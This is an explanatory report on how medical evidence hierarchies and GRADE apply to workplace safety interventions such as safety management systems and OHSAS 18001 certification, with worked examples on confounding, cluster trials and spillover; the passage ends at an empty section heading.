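# Evidence hierarchies from medicine applied to organizational safety interventions

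## Background: how medicine ranks evidence and what organizations do for safety

An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how well they protect conclusions about cause and effect from bias, or systematic error. Doctors and health agencies use these rankings to decide how much to trust claims that a treatment works. Randomized trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, rank near the top. Observational studies, in which researchers compare treated and untreated people without having assigned the treatment, rank lower, and expert opinion comes last or is left out. Since the 1990s, governments have adopted much of this ranking to judge programs in policing, schooling and welfare. Researchers have also applied it to organizational safety interventions, which are deliberate changes to an organization's management, staffing, inspection or coordination, made to prevent harm.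 Examples include an airline setting up confidential incident reporting and an AI company requiring a review before it releases a model.

### Why medicine began to rank evidence

For most of its history, medicine relied on the judgment of senior doctors and on reasoning from how the body works, and both can be wrong at once. From the late 1950s, Benjamin Spock's best-selling manual for parents advised laying babies to sleep on their fronts because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Parents had a respected adviser and a plausible mechanism, but no comparison of what happened to babies in the two positions. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of later observational studies, which found that the odds of sudden infant death were about four and a half times as high for babies who slept on their fronts.

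In a 1972 book, the Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane complained that many practices doctors believed effective had no randomized trials supporting them (*How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*). Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada coined the term "evidence-based medicine" in 1991. In *Evidence-Based Medicine*, the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group (1992) announced a new paradigm that put less weight on "intuition, unsystematic clinical experience, and pathophysiologic rationale", which means reasoning from the mechanism of a disease to what ought to cure it. The group still accepted experience and mechanism as grounds for a decision, but not as sufficient ones. It wanted doctors to search the research literature and apply formal rules to what they found.

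In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination sorted evidence by study design alone, according to *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (GRADE Working Group, 2004). Randomized trials counted as good evidence, observational studies as fair, and expert opinion as poor. A later version of the scale, printed in *Periodic health examination, 1999 update* (1999), has "opinions of respected authorities" on the lowest level. The next level up includes dramatic results without any control group, with penicillin in the 1940s as the example.

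### The Australian ladder, rung by rung

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), which funds medical research and issues health guidelines, adopted a four-level hierarchy in 1999 and later revised it. The table gives the revised levels for questions about interventions, following Cancer Australia's *NHMRC Evidence Hierarchy*.

| Level | Study design | What the researchers do |
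|---|---|---|
| I | Systematic review of level II studies | Find all the randomized trials on a question and weigh them together |
| II | Randomized controlled trial | Let chance decide who receives the intervention |
| III-1 | Pseudorandomized controlled trial | Assign by a rule such as alternation, for example every second patient |
| III-2 | Comparative study with concurrent controls | Compare treated and untreated groups over the same period, without a lottery |
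| III-3 | Comparative study without concurrent controls | Compare a treated group with an earlier one, with a separate study, or with its own past trend |
| IV | Case series | Measure only those who received the intervention, afterwards or before and after |

Level III-2 includes several designs. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who did and did not receive a treatment and compare their outcomes. In a case-control study, they start with people who did and did not have the outcome and check whether each had received the treatment. In an interrupted time series, they track a measure over many points in time and look for a break in the pattern when the intervention begins. This design belongs to level III-2 if it has a concurrent control group and to level III-3 otherwise.

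This hierarchy omits expert opinion, but the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine places it at the fifth and lowest level of its scale. In the version reproduced in *Methods of muscle spasticity assessment in children with cerebral palsy*, that level also includes conclusions drawn from physiology, laboratory work or first principles. An engineer's argument that a safeguard must work because of how the plant works would presumably belong there too.

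In *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* (2009), Merlin, Weston and Tooher describe their revision of the hierarchy. They removed phrases such as "well designed" so that a study's level depends only on its design. A careless randomized trial and a careful one therefore both sit at level II. The revisers had found people relying on the level for the entire appraisal, but they meant it to be a first sorting. A reviewer would next check the quality of each study and then weigh the whole body of evidence, including whether it applies to the case at hand. They also conceded that some harms are too rare for a randomized trial to capture, in which case lower levels "may be the only type of evidence that is practically achievable".

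### What random assignment does

Medicine ranks randomized trials first because of a problem called confounding, in which a third factor influences both who receives a treatment and how they fare. Suppose that a drug has no effect. Of 200 patients with an illness, 100 have mild cases and 100 have severe ones; 80 percent of the mild cases recover and 40 percent of the severe ones. Doctors give the drug mostly to mild cases, so 80 mild and 20 severe patients take it, while 20 mild and 80 severe patients do not. Among the 100 treated patients, 64 mild and 8 severe patients recover, for a total of 72. Among the 100 untreated patients, 16 mild and 32 severe patients recover, for a total of 48. The useless drug therefore seems to raise the recovery rate by 24 percentage points.

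What the comparison picks up is a sum:

observed difference = effect of the drug on those who took it + difference the two groups would have shown without it

In this example, 24 = 0 + 24. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug, each group will contain about 50 mild and 50 severe patients, about 60 in each group will recover, and the second term will fall to roughly zero. Any remaining difference is due to the drug or to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

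Observational researchers can adjust for severity by comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe. This works perfectly in the example, but only for factors that somebody has thought of and measured well. For years, case-control studies linked coffee to pancreatic cancer, and the risk appeared to rise with the amount people drank. Guyatt and colleagues explain that smoking caused the link, because smokers drank more coffee and heavy smokers drank the most. Randomly assigning people to drink coffee or not would have spread the smokers evenly between the groups even if nobody had suspected tobacco, which is the main advantage of randomization over adjustment.

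Randomization balances groups only on average, and small groups can easily end up unbalanced. If four of eight factories are well run and four are badly run, there are 70 possible draws that divide them into two groups of four. Only 36 of these split the well-run factories evenly. The other 34 put three or all four of them in the same group. A split this uneven is very unlikely with hundreds of patients. A study of eight factories could therefore be properly randomized and rated level II, but its result could still be due to a chance difference between the groups.

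### GRADE: rating the whole body of evidence

Ranking evidence by study design alone does not settle whether a small, poorly designed trial should count as top-level evidence, or what to do when good trials disagree. The 2004 paper on grading systems raised both questions. The group behind it had formed informally in 2000 to fix such problems, and it developed GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 120 organizations now endorse or use GRADE, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. In *Assessing certainty of evidence*, the NHMRC, the Australian council that issued the ladder, now directs its guideline writers to GRADE.

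GRADE users rate all the studies on a question together, one outcome at a time, so the same drug may have strong evidence for pain relief and weak evidence for survival. For each outcome, they rate the certainty of the evidence at one of four levels. High certainty means the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low certainty means it may well be substantially different, and very low certainty means it is likely to be substantially different.

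Study design sets the starting point. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low, because confounding may persist after any statistical adjustment. (Practice varies at the margin: NHMRC has non-randomized trials start at high as well.) Raters can then take off one or two levels for each of five reasons, which BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* sets out:

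- Risk of bias: flaws in the design or conduct of the studies, such as the loss of many participants before the end.
- Imprecision: a range of plausible effects so wide that the right decision would differ between its two ends.
- Inconsistency: results that differ from study to study by more than chance would explain.
- Indirectness: a mismatch between the people, interventions or outcomes in the studies and those at issue. Surrogate outcomes, which stand in for the harm that matters when that harm is too rare or too slow to count, fall under this heading.
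- Publication bias: the disappearance of unwelcome results. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 38 had positive results and 37 of those reached print; of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 did not, and 11 appeared as though they were positive.

Three things can raise a rating, mostly for observational studies. The first is a very large effect. The second is a dose-response gradient, where the effect increases with the amount of treatment, although the coffee studies also showed one. The third is remaining confounding that would work against the finding, as when the sickest patients received the drug and still did better. Applying these criteria takes judgment, and BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. GRADE requires each of them to state their reasons.

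By 2025 the GRADE guidance was spread across about twenty years of papers, and some of it was out of date. That year Guyatt and other methodologists published a condensed version, Core GRADE, in seven *BMJ* articles. The GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed it. Core GRADE keeps the four levels, the starting points and the five reasons to rate down. It no longer counts confounding that works against the finding as a reason to rate up, though the GRADE Working Group still does. Under its thresholds for effect size, raters consider adding one level if an intervention at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. By this rule the studies of babies' sleeping positions would move from low to moderate.

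Guyatt and colleagues also give an example of a case series, a study with no comparison group, that can receive a high rating. Among more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per thousand had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Hardly anyone has a spontaneous perforation in a given month, so the rate without a colonoscopy is effectively known. When that rate isn't known, a case series is almost always rated very low.

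### From medicine to public policy

Criminologists were among the first to borrow the idea. For a 1997 report to the US Congress, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues at the University of Maryland built the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, on which higher numbers mean stronger evidence, the reverse of the order in medicine. Level 1 is a correlation between a program and crime at a single point in time, level 3 is a comparison of similar places or groups with and without the program, and level 5 is random assignment. The report listed a program as working only if it had at least two favorable evaluations at level 3 or above. This standard was lower than medicine's, and the units studied were often places or institutions, which makes the scale somewhat more relevant to judging a change to an organization.

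The Campbell Collaboration, founded in 2000, produces systematic reviews on crime, education and social welfare, as the older Cochrane Collaboration does for health care. The British government set up a network of What Works centers in 2013 to collect and rate evidence for public services. The center for local economic growth accepts only studies at level 3 or above on an adapted Maryland scale. In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which became law in January 2019, requires federal agencies to write plans for gathering evidence and to appoint evaluation officers, but it does not rank study designs.

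### Safety management systems

The safety management system (SMS) is probably the most widespread organizational safety intervention. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for Australia's transport accident investigator, defines an SMS as a planned, documented and verifiable method of managing hazards and their risks. In a company with an SMS, managers formally commit to safety and named staff are responsible for it. The company looks for hazards and acts on them, investigates incidents, audits its procedures, tracks how safe the operation is, and revises the system when it falls short. The components vary a good deal. Australia's aviation regulator lists 15, while the country's rail regulations list 29, including fatigue, procurement, document control and "safety culture".

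The SMS grew out of a change in who is responsible for safety. Until the 1970s governments wrote detailed technical rules and inspectors checked that companies followed them, an approach nicknamed "boots, belts and buckles". In 1972 Britain's Robens Committee recommended that managers take responsibility for the risks their organizations create. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 required employers to protect their workers as far as was reasonably practicable, and this philosophy of managers' responsibility became known as self-regulation. After a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxins in 1976, European law came to require systematic safety management at sites that handle dangerous substances. The inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform accident of 1988 led to similar requirements offshore.

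Companies that had once followed rules now had to show that they were managing their own risks, and they wanted to know how. Regulators responded by collecting activities that looked like best practice. Thomas calls the result an "arbitrary collection of activities" and finds that regulators adopted it largely on expert opinion and face validity, the grounds that evidence-based medicine was meant to displace. He therefore classified the studies of safety management systems (SMS) by the NHMRC evidence hierarchy, and most of them ranked low. He thought the hierarchy could "easily be applied to other domains".

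That last step needs more argument than he gives it. In *Core GRADE 1*, Guyatt (2025) intends the method for recommendations about the care of individual patients, and NHMRC accepts that even in public health a randomized trial is not always the best design for informing a decision. A drug trial can give thousands of people the same pill, but an SMS has dozens of parts that each company adapts to its own operations. A regulator may have only a handful of companies to compare, and they may all go decades without the accident in question. A standard built for treating patients may therefore not suit changes made to organizations.

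## What the ranking says about safety management systems

Thomas searched seven journal databases for the phrase "safety management systems" and its variants. From 2,009 articles, he kept the 37 that were in English, were published between 1980 and 2012, and reported research that measured a safety outcome in numbers. He placed one of the 37 at level I of the NHMRC ladder, one at level II, 19 at level III and 16 at level IV. Five came from aviation or shipping and none from rail, although the review was meant to guide all three industries. Twenty-three concerned ordinary injuries at work. The other 14 dealt with systems for preventing catastrophic accidents and showed no consistent effect.

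Even these grades are too high. Level I is for reviews of randomized trials, but the study placed there, *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007), covers 13 studies, only one of which was a randomized trial. A note to the hierarchy, printed with *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment*, limits any other review to the level of the studies it covers, which here would mostly mean level III or IV. The single trial is probably the one that Thomas put at level II. If so, the evidence at the top two levels includes only one randomized trial. One of the level III studies is a narrative review, which has no level in the hierarchy.

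A more basic problem is that the hierarchy ranks studies of interventions, and most of these studies did not include one. Thomas's appendix has a column for the specific intervention, but he could fill it in for only four of the 37 studies. In most of the others, researchers observed companies or workers without intervening and compared those with more safety management to those with less.

### The one randomized trial

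*Assessing and intervening on OSH programmes* (LaMontagne, Barbeau and colleagues, 2004) reports the level II study, a trial at American factories. The trial grew out of a cancer-prevention project that offered health promotion, such as help with quitting smoking, at 17 large manufacturing sites, 15 of which finished. Eight of the 15, chosen at random, received health promotion and advice on managing safety, and the other seven received only health promotion. Over 16 months, project staff, including a specialist in workplace hazards, had about 18 contacts on safety with managers at each of the eight sites. They urged senior managers to take charge of safety, involve employees in it and remove hazards at the source.

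To measure the result, the team interviewed one person at each site, usually the safety manager, before and after the intervention. The interview covered 91 yes-or-no items, which the researchers converted into a score out of 100. Management commitment and employee participation together counted for up to 36 points, workplace analysis for 28, hazard prevention for 24 and training for 12. The sites that received safety advice improved more than the others on all four parts, but the difference was statistically significant only for commitment and participation.

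The factories therefore received the advice at random, but the outcome was a manager's description of the factory's safety program. Managers at the eight advised sites had just spent 16 months hearing what a good program contains, so some of them may only have learned the right answers. The team's final report, *OSH Program Evaluation in Manufacturing and Small Business*, also describes evidence closer to actual harm. Specialists walked through the factories and rated the protection against hazardous substances. Those ratings improved somewhat more at the advised sites, but the difference was not significant. Workers' accounts of their conditions showed no significant change attributable to the advice. In a preliminary analysis of data from before the trial, the program scores were not related to the walk-through ratings.

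The researchers did not report injuries. Their study stays at level II all the same, since its level depends only on its design.

A factory can score highly on its safety program and still be unsafe. *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2005) describes an inquiry into a fatal explosion at an Esso gas plant. Esso's management system had a reputation as a model, but the commissioners concluded that developing and maintaining it had diverted attention from what was happening in the plant.

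### When one questionnaire supplies both cause and effect

Fifteen of the 16 studies at level IV are surveys. In a typical one, researchers ask workers how committed their managers are to safety, how well the company communicates its rules, and how safely they themselves behave. The researchers then fit a statistical model that assumes management influences behavior. They have no comparison group without a safety management system, and often no accident records.

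Such surveys suffer from what psychologists call common-method variance, or common-method bias: two answers can agree because they come from the same person on the same form. A worker who likes the company may rate everything about it favorably, while a worker with a grudge may do the opposite. Suppose that a worker's general opinion of the company has a correlation of 0.7 with her rating of the managers and also 0.7 with her rating of her own safety, and that nothing else connects the two ratings. They will still correlate with each other:

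0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

Most social scientists would regard 0.49 as a strong relationship, but in this example the managers have no influence on safety. A larger survey would only produce a more precise estimate of the same misleading number.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the outcome separately instead of asking the same people about it. In one of Thomas's 37 studies, researchers asked Australian road-maintenance workers about safety at their company and then had observers record how safely the workers behaved. They found no relationship between the workers' answers and their behavior. One study of road crews is limited evidence, and Thomas suggests that the effect of an SMS may show up in the record of the whole organization and not in individual behavior. But 18 of the 37 studies relied entirely on what people said about their own safety, and even at level III many researchers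 relied on a safety manager's opinion of how well the company had implemented its system.

The remaining 19 studies used more objective measures, such as injury rates or observed behavior, and most of those on ordinary injuries were favorable. In an Italian study, companies with an SMS averaged 7.03 accidents a year, compared with 15.05 for companies without one. Findings differed much more on which parts of an SMS matter. In Thai construction, the parts that mattered were accident investigation, inspections, control of subcontractors and safety incentives. In American manufacturing, they were identifying hazards, tracking efforts to control them, and health promotion. Spanish researchers pointed to quality-management tools and giving workers more say.

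Industries may really differ in this way, but chance could produce the same pattern. If none of the 15 components on the Australian aviation regulator's list had any effect, and a researcher tested each one separately at the usual 5 percent threshold, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent (assuming independent tests). With the 29 components in the rail regulations, it would be about 77 percent. Because these false positives would arise by chance, one would expect them to involve different components in each study.

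### A conclusion stronger than its grades

Thomas warns readers not to trust findings from the lower levels of the ladder too freely, and 35 of the 37 studies he reviewed are at level III or IV. He also writes that even the most recent research cannot adequately show whether an SMS works. Yet the safety message at the front of his report is that adopting one "does appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk industries", and that companies that invest properly should receive "a positive return on safety".

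His own grading does not support this message. The most favorable studies with objective measures concern everyday injuries in factories and on building sites, so the words "high-risk industries" extend the finding to places where he found no consistent result. Most of the researchers also did not establish that the SMS preceded the good safety record. Confounding is a problem here too, because a well-run company is likely to have both fewer accidents and orderly paperwork.

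Thomas also has an argument that does not depend on the studies. He observes that nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes, because some interventions plainly work. He argues that accident investigation needs no trial either, because a company has to find out what caused an accident to stop it from happening again. This is a persuasive case for investigating accidents somehow, but a much weaker one for a package of 15 or 29 activities that compete for the same staff and money. Parachutes make an enormous difference, and everyone knows roughly what happens to people who jump without one, but nobody knows nearly as much about what would happen to an airline that dropped its safety committee. Thomas worries that the growing list of components may spread effort so thinly that the important ones suffer, in which case a longer list could make a company less safe.

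He also reassures Australian companies that their regulations match the best practice of other countries. But by his own account, regulators assembled that practice from activities that seemed sensible, so agreement among countries adds little evidence that it works.

### Other reviews of similar evidence

Several other teams have reviewed research on safety at work. Robson and colleagues published the 2005 report for Canada's Institute for Work & Health and the 2007 article that Thomas placed at level I. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) covered a much wider range of interventions in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration. The most recent review, *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), is a review of reviews that the research institute RAND Europe carried out for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British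 safety charity.

| Review | Question | Studies | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robson and colleagues, 2005 | Do management systems for health and safety at work protect employees and save money? | 9 of moderate quality: 4 of voluntary systems, 5 of systems required by law | All favorable, but too little evidence to recommend for or against |
| Robson and colleagues, 2007 | The same | 13: 1 randomized trial, 6 time series, 2 before-and-after, 1 non-randomized comparison, 2 cross-sectional, 1 after-only | Mostly favorable, some null results, none unfavorable; the same conclusion |
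| Dyreborg and colleagues, 2022 | Which kinds of intervention prevent accidents at work? | 100: 16 randomized trials, 30 controlled before-and-after studies, 54 with repeated measurements over time | Engineering controls work best; evidence on audits and certification is insufficient or limited |
| Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025 | What reviews have appeared since 2015, and how good is the evidence in them? | 53 reviews, 2 of them on organizational and management interventions | Underlying studies mostly poor, with few objective measures |

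Robson and colleagues had much the same kind of evidence as Thomas but drew a more cautious conclusion. Every study in their 2005 report was favorable, and some effects were large. In two studies of voluntary systems, workers' compensation insurance premiums fell by 23 and 52 percent. But three of the four studies of voluntary systems took place at a single workplace, where anything else that changed in those years could have produced the fall. The reviewers also suspected publication bias, and companies do have little reason to write articles about new systems that disappoint them.

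"Favorable" was also a loose category. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a unit at the University of York that appraised published reviews, noted that Robson and colleagues could record an effect as positive in their 2007 review without a test of statistical significance. The Centre considered the review generally well conducted and its cautious conclusion justified. Its summary also identifies the one high-quality study as the randomized trial, with no data on outcomes.

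The Campbell review shows that better research on workplace safety is possible. Of its 100 studies, 46 were randomized trials or controlled before-and-after studies, in which researchers measure a treated and an untreated group before and after the change. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality. They found strong evidence that interventions aimed at groups or organizations prevent more accidents than attempts to change individual behavior. Engineering controls, such as machine guards, were the most effective, particularly when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Laws and their enforcement had smaller effects, and safety training did little without other measures.

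The finding about organizations is not clear support for safety management systems, because Dyreborg and colleagues used a very broad category and engineering accounts for much of its success. They judged the evidence insufficient or limited for "soft regulation such as audits and certification systems", which is how outsiders usually check an SMS. Perhaps an SMS prevents injuries mainly when it leads a company to fit a guard or remove a dangerous chemical. The review is consistent with this idea, but the reviewers did not test it.

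Of the 53 reviews examined for Lloyd's Register Foundation, 12 dealt with education and training, another 12 with protective equipment and reducing exposure to hazards, and only two with organizational and management interventions. The example given for that last category is leadership by supervisors, which is much narrower than an SMS. Most of the reviews that assessed the quality of their studies found it poor or middling, citing small samples, dropouts and reliance on self-reports. Several warned that such flaws inflate the apparent effect. The reviews also had no agreed way of judging quality, and used 16 different appraisal tools. Seven used GRADE.

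### Certified workplaces and their matches

The strongest evidence on injuries comes from a study published after all but the last of these reviews. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace health and safety and became the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. To be certified, a workplace had to show an outside auditor that it had certain procedures, but not that it had a low injury rate. A buyer choosing between suppliers therefore could not assume that the certified one was safer.

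In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) linked certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury figures for individual American workplaces. They found that workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces that did not seek it. Because of this selection effect, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would overstate the standard's effect on safety.

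The researchers dealt with it in two steps. First, they used propensity score matching. They estimated each workplace's probability of seeking certification from what they knew about it, then paired each certified workplace with an uncertified one that had a similar probability. Second, they compared the trends of the two over several years before and after certification, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School describes the procedure in a publication by BSI, a company that itself sells certification.

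Some invented figures show why both steps matter. Suppose that certified workplaces go from 10 injuries a year to 7, their matches from 10 to 8.75, and uncertified workplaces in general from 14 to 12.25. Someone who looked only at the later figures would compare 7 with 12.25 and credit certification with a 43 percent reduction. Someone who followed only the certified workplaces would see a fall from 10 to 7, or 30 percent. The matched comparison removes the part of that fall which happened without a certificate:

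effect = (7 − 10) − (8.75 − 10) = −1.75 injuries a year

Without certification, these workplaces would have had about 8.75 injuries, so the reduction is 1.75 out of 8.75, or 20 percent. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the same reduction for all injuries and illnesses, and a 24 percent reduction for cases serious enough to require a job transfer or restriction.

The calculation assumes that, without the certificate, the certified workplaces would have followed the same trend as their matches. This could fail if, for example, a new director who cares about safety buys better machinery and applies for certification in the same year. Matching on past records would not account for that change. The injury figures may also be unreliable because employers supply them. Robson and colleagues mention a concern that a management system focused on lost-time injuries can create pressure to suppress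 reports. But a good system might encourage workers to report injuries they used to hide, in which case the true reduction would be larger than 20 percent.

An earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), points the same way. It examined 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges and found that safety improved more after certification than would have been expected without it. The gains were larger in more complex operations and in tightly coupled ones, where a problem at one stage quickly affects the next.

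The study by Viswanathan and colleagues belongs at level III-2 of the NHMRC hierarchy, which includes controlled before-and-after studies. Thomas gave the same level to the Italian comparison of 7.03 accidents with 15.05. The hierarchy doesn't distinguish between the two studies, even though Viswanathan and colleagues accounted for differences that existed before certification, while the Italian team reported a contrast between adopters and non-adopters.

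### Rating the evidence with GRADE

GRADE allows finer distinctions, but its users must start with a specific question. A reasonable one is whether certification to a standard such as OHSAS 18001 reduces ordinary workplace injuries compared with no certification.

The randomized trial by LaMontagne and colleagues drops out at once, because it has no data on injuries. The remaining evidence is observational and starts at low. Raters would then consider the five reasons for taking off a level:

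- **Risk of bias.** The low starting point already allows for unknown differences between companies, such as the new director. The surveys and self-assessments deserve a further deduction, but raters can set them aside and rely on the matched study, which does not need one.
- **Imprecision.** This is a serious problem for studies of a single workplace. It is probably less serious for a study that used two decades of certificates and national injury data.
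- **Inconsistency.** The estimates vary from about a fifth fewer injuries to about half, but weaker controls for selection could explain the larger ones. Most results point in the same direction, so a deduction is hard to justify.
- **Indirectness.** The matched study measured injuries themselves, in ordinary American workplaces. For a decision about such workplaces the evidence is direct.
- **Publication bias.** Robson and colleagues had reason to suspect it, and Dyreborg and colleagues could not assess it. A strict rater might take off a level here, though the suspicion falls mainly on the small studies.

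None of the reasons for adding a level applies. A 20 percent reduction is well short of Core GRADE's threshold of a halved risk. The Italian figures just reach that threshold, since 7.03 is 47 percent of 15.05. But the American study shows that safer workplaces may be the ones that seek certification, so part of the Italian gap may have existed beforehand. Norwegian businesses that had fully implemented their systems had better safety records than those that had not, which weakly suggests a dose-response gradient, but a company that completes its safety program is probably also better managed. The GRADE Working Group's remaining reason is confounding that works against the finding, but here safer workplaces sought certification, which would exaggerate its benefit.

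The rating is therefore low. In GRADE's terms, this means the true effect may well differ substantially from a 20 percent reduction. A rater more concerned about publication bias could defend a rating of very low, but a rating of moderate would be hard to defend.

The rating is lower for questions beyond certification and everyday injuries. For the mixed systems in Thomas's 37 studies, raters would have to take off a level for the self-reports and circular surveys, which leaves a rating of very low. Claims about which components matter also rate very low, for the same reasons and because the results conflict. The rating for catastrophic accidents is very low too, because evidence about cuts and falls applies to them only indirectly.

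### Little good evidence is not evidence of no effect

A rating of low or very low means that little is known about an effect, which could be large, small or zero. *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), the Institute for Work & Health's plain-language summary of Robson's article, states that the problem is a lack of research and that the reviewers had not found the systems ineffective.

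After the trial in large factories, LaMontagne and colleagues ran a second one at 24 small manufacturers, giving 12 of them 18 months of similar advice. The program score rose by 3.6 points at the advised firms and fell by 4.0 at the others, but the trial was too small to distinguish this difference of 7.6 points from chance (p = 0.22). In their abstract, the researchers write that the intervention "was not associated with greater improvements", even though the advised firms did improve more. Working back from the p-value gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −5 to +20 points, so the trial cannot rule out either slight harm or a gain of a fifth of the whole scale.

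Evidence of no effect requires a narrow confidence interval close to zero, which takes a large study or many small ones. The Campbell reviewers made a similar distinction between evidence of no effect and a lack of evidence. They reported finding no effect on accidents from physical training such as strength exercises and stretching. For audits and certification, they reported only that the evidence was insufficient or limited, and they called for more research.

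Disappointing trends also need careful interpretation. Thomas cites researchers in Singapore who found no significant improvement in construction safety after about ten years of safety management systems and audits. If builders had meanwhile taken on taller towers and less experienced workers, the systems could have prevented accidents even though the industry's record didn't improve. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare sites that used the systems with similar sites that didn't.

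## Testing an intervention on whole workplaces: lotteries and their alternatives

Researchers can assign workplaces to an intervention at random, much as they assign patients in a drug trial. In a cluster randomized trial, they assign whole groups, such as factories or hospitals, and everyone in a group gets the same treatment. LaMontagne and colleagues did this with their 15 American factories. Assigning individual workers would hardly have been feasible, since a plant manager cannot run a new safety program for every second worker on an assembly line, and even if she could, the other workers would soon pick it up. Assigning whole workplaces avoids that problem, but it usually gives a trial less statistical power than assigning the same number of people individually.

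### Why 5,000 workers can count as 2,500

People who work in the same place share managers, machines and hazards, so their injury records tend to be alike. Researchers therefore learn less from a second worker at the same plant than from a worker at another plant. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in an outcome that lies between workplaces. It ranges from 0, when colleagues are no more alike than strangers, to 1, when everyone at a workplace has the same outcome.

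With m workers in each workplace, clustering multiplies the variance of the trial's estimate by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the sum of 1 for a worker's own variation and ρ for each of her m − 1 colleagues, where ρ is the correlation between colleagues' outcomes. Suppose a trial covers 100 workplaces of 50 workers each, and ρ is 0.02. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the trial's 5,000 workers provide about as much information as 2,500 independent workers (5,000 / 1.98). A researcher who analyzed the data as if all 5,000 were independent would underestimate the margin of error by almost a third. If the intervention did nothing, she would still find a "significant" effect about 16 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

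Recruiting more people at the same workplaces adds little information. With 500 workers in each of the 100 workplaces, the trial would have 50,000 participants but only as much information as about 4,600 independent participants. Doubling the number of workplaces to 200, with 50 workers each, would raise that to about 5,100. If the outcome belongs to the workplace as a whole, such as a score for its safety program or an explosion that destroys it, ρ reaches its maximum of 1, the design effect is 50, and the original 5,000 workers count as 100.

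A lottery also balances the groups less well when there are few workplaces, as with the eight factories in the earlier example. Researchers with only a few sites can pair similar ones and toss a coin within each pair, which rules out the most lopsided draws.

### Starting at different times

Managers who have decided that a practice is a good idea may refuse to withhold it from half their sites. They may still accept a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually adopts the practice and chance decides the order. Suppose that a company wants confidential incident reporting at all 12 of its plants but has enough trainers to start only three plants each quarter. It draws lots for the order:

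| Plants | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three drawn | Old | New | New | New | New |
| Next three | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| Next three | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| Last three | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

The company gets its rollout, and researchers can compare plants that have started with plants that are still waiting, and each plant with its own past.

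The "new" cells come later than the "old" ones, by two quarters on average in this table. If injuries were falling by 3 percent a quarter for unrelated reasons, comparing all the new cells with all the old ones would make a useless system appear to reduce injuries by about 6 percent. The analysis has to account for calendar time, mainly by comparing plants within the same quarter. Most of the evidence therefore comes from quarters 2 to 4, since no plant has started in quarter 1 and all have started by quarter 5. The design also suits practices that act quickly. If incident reporting took two years to prevent an injury, this trial would end before the benefit appeared.

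### Everyone knows who got it

In many drug trials, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, but managers will know whether their factory has been given a new safety committee. Those in the treated group may try harder for a while and change how they record injuries.

As with certification, managers may hide injuries or begin to report more of them. The economist David Levine (2012) testified to Congress that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. An inspection that makes a workplace safer can therefore seem to make it more dangerous if the inspector also insists on complete records.

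Researchers can reduce this problem by taking injury data from a source that the intervention does not affect. They can also blind themselves, even if they can't blind the workplaces. In a study of federal inspections, described in an online appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the researchers hid from themselves which workplaces OSHA had chosen. They then assigned imaginary inspections at random 500 times and looked for the statistical model that most reliably estimated the effect of these inspections as zero. This left them less room to choose a model because they liked its results.

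### When the treatment leaks

A safety intervention at one workplace can affect others, because managers talk to one another and head offices issue instructions to every site, whereas a pill works only on the patient who takes it. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, looked for such spillover from randomly assigned OSHA inspections. In the four years after an inspection, the rate of injuries requiring days away from work fell by 2.2 percent at the same company's other sites, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same OSHA region. The researchers detected no effect on neighboring workplaces that belonged to other companies.

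Spillover benefits workers, but it makes a trial underestimate an intervention's effect. If an intervention cuts injuries by 10 percent at the treated sites and by 2 percent at the untreated ones, comparing them will show a reduction of only about 8 percent. Researchers can avoid most of this bias by assigning whole companies or by studying single-site companies.

### California's inspection lottery

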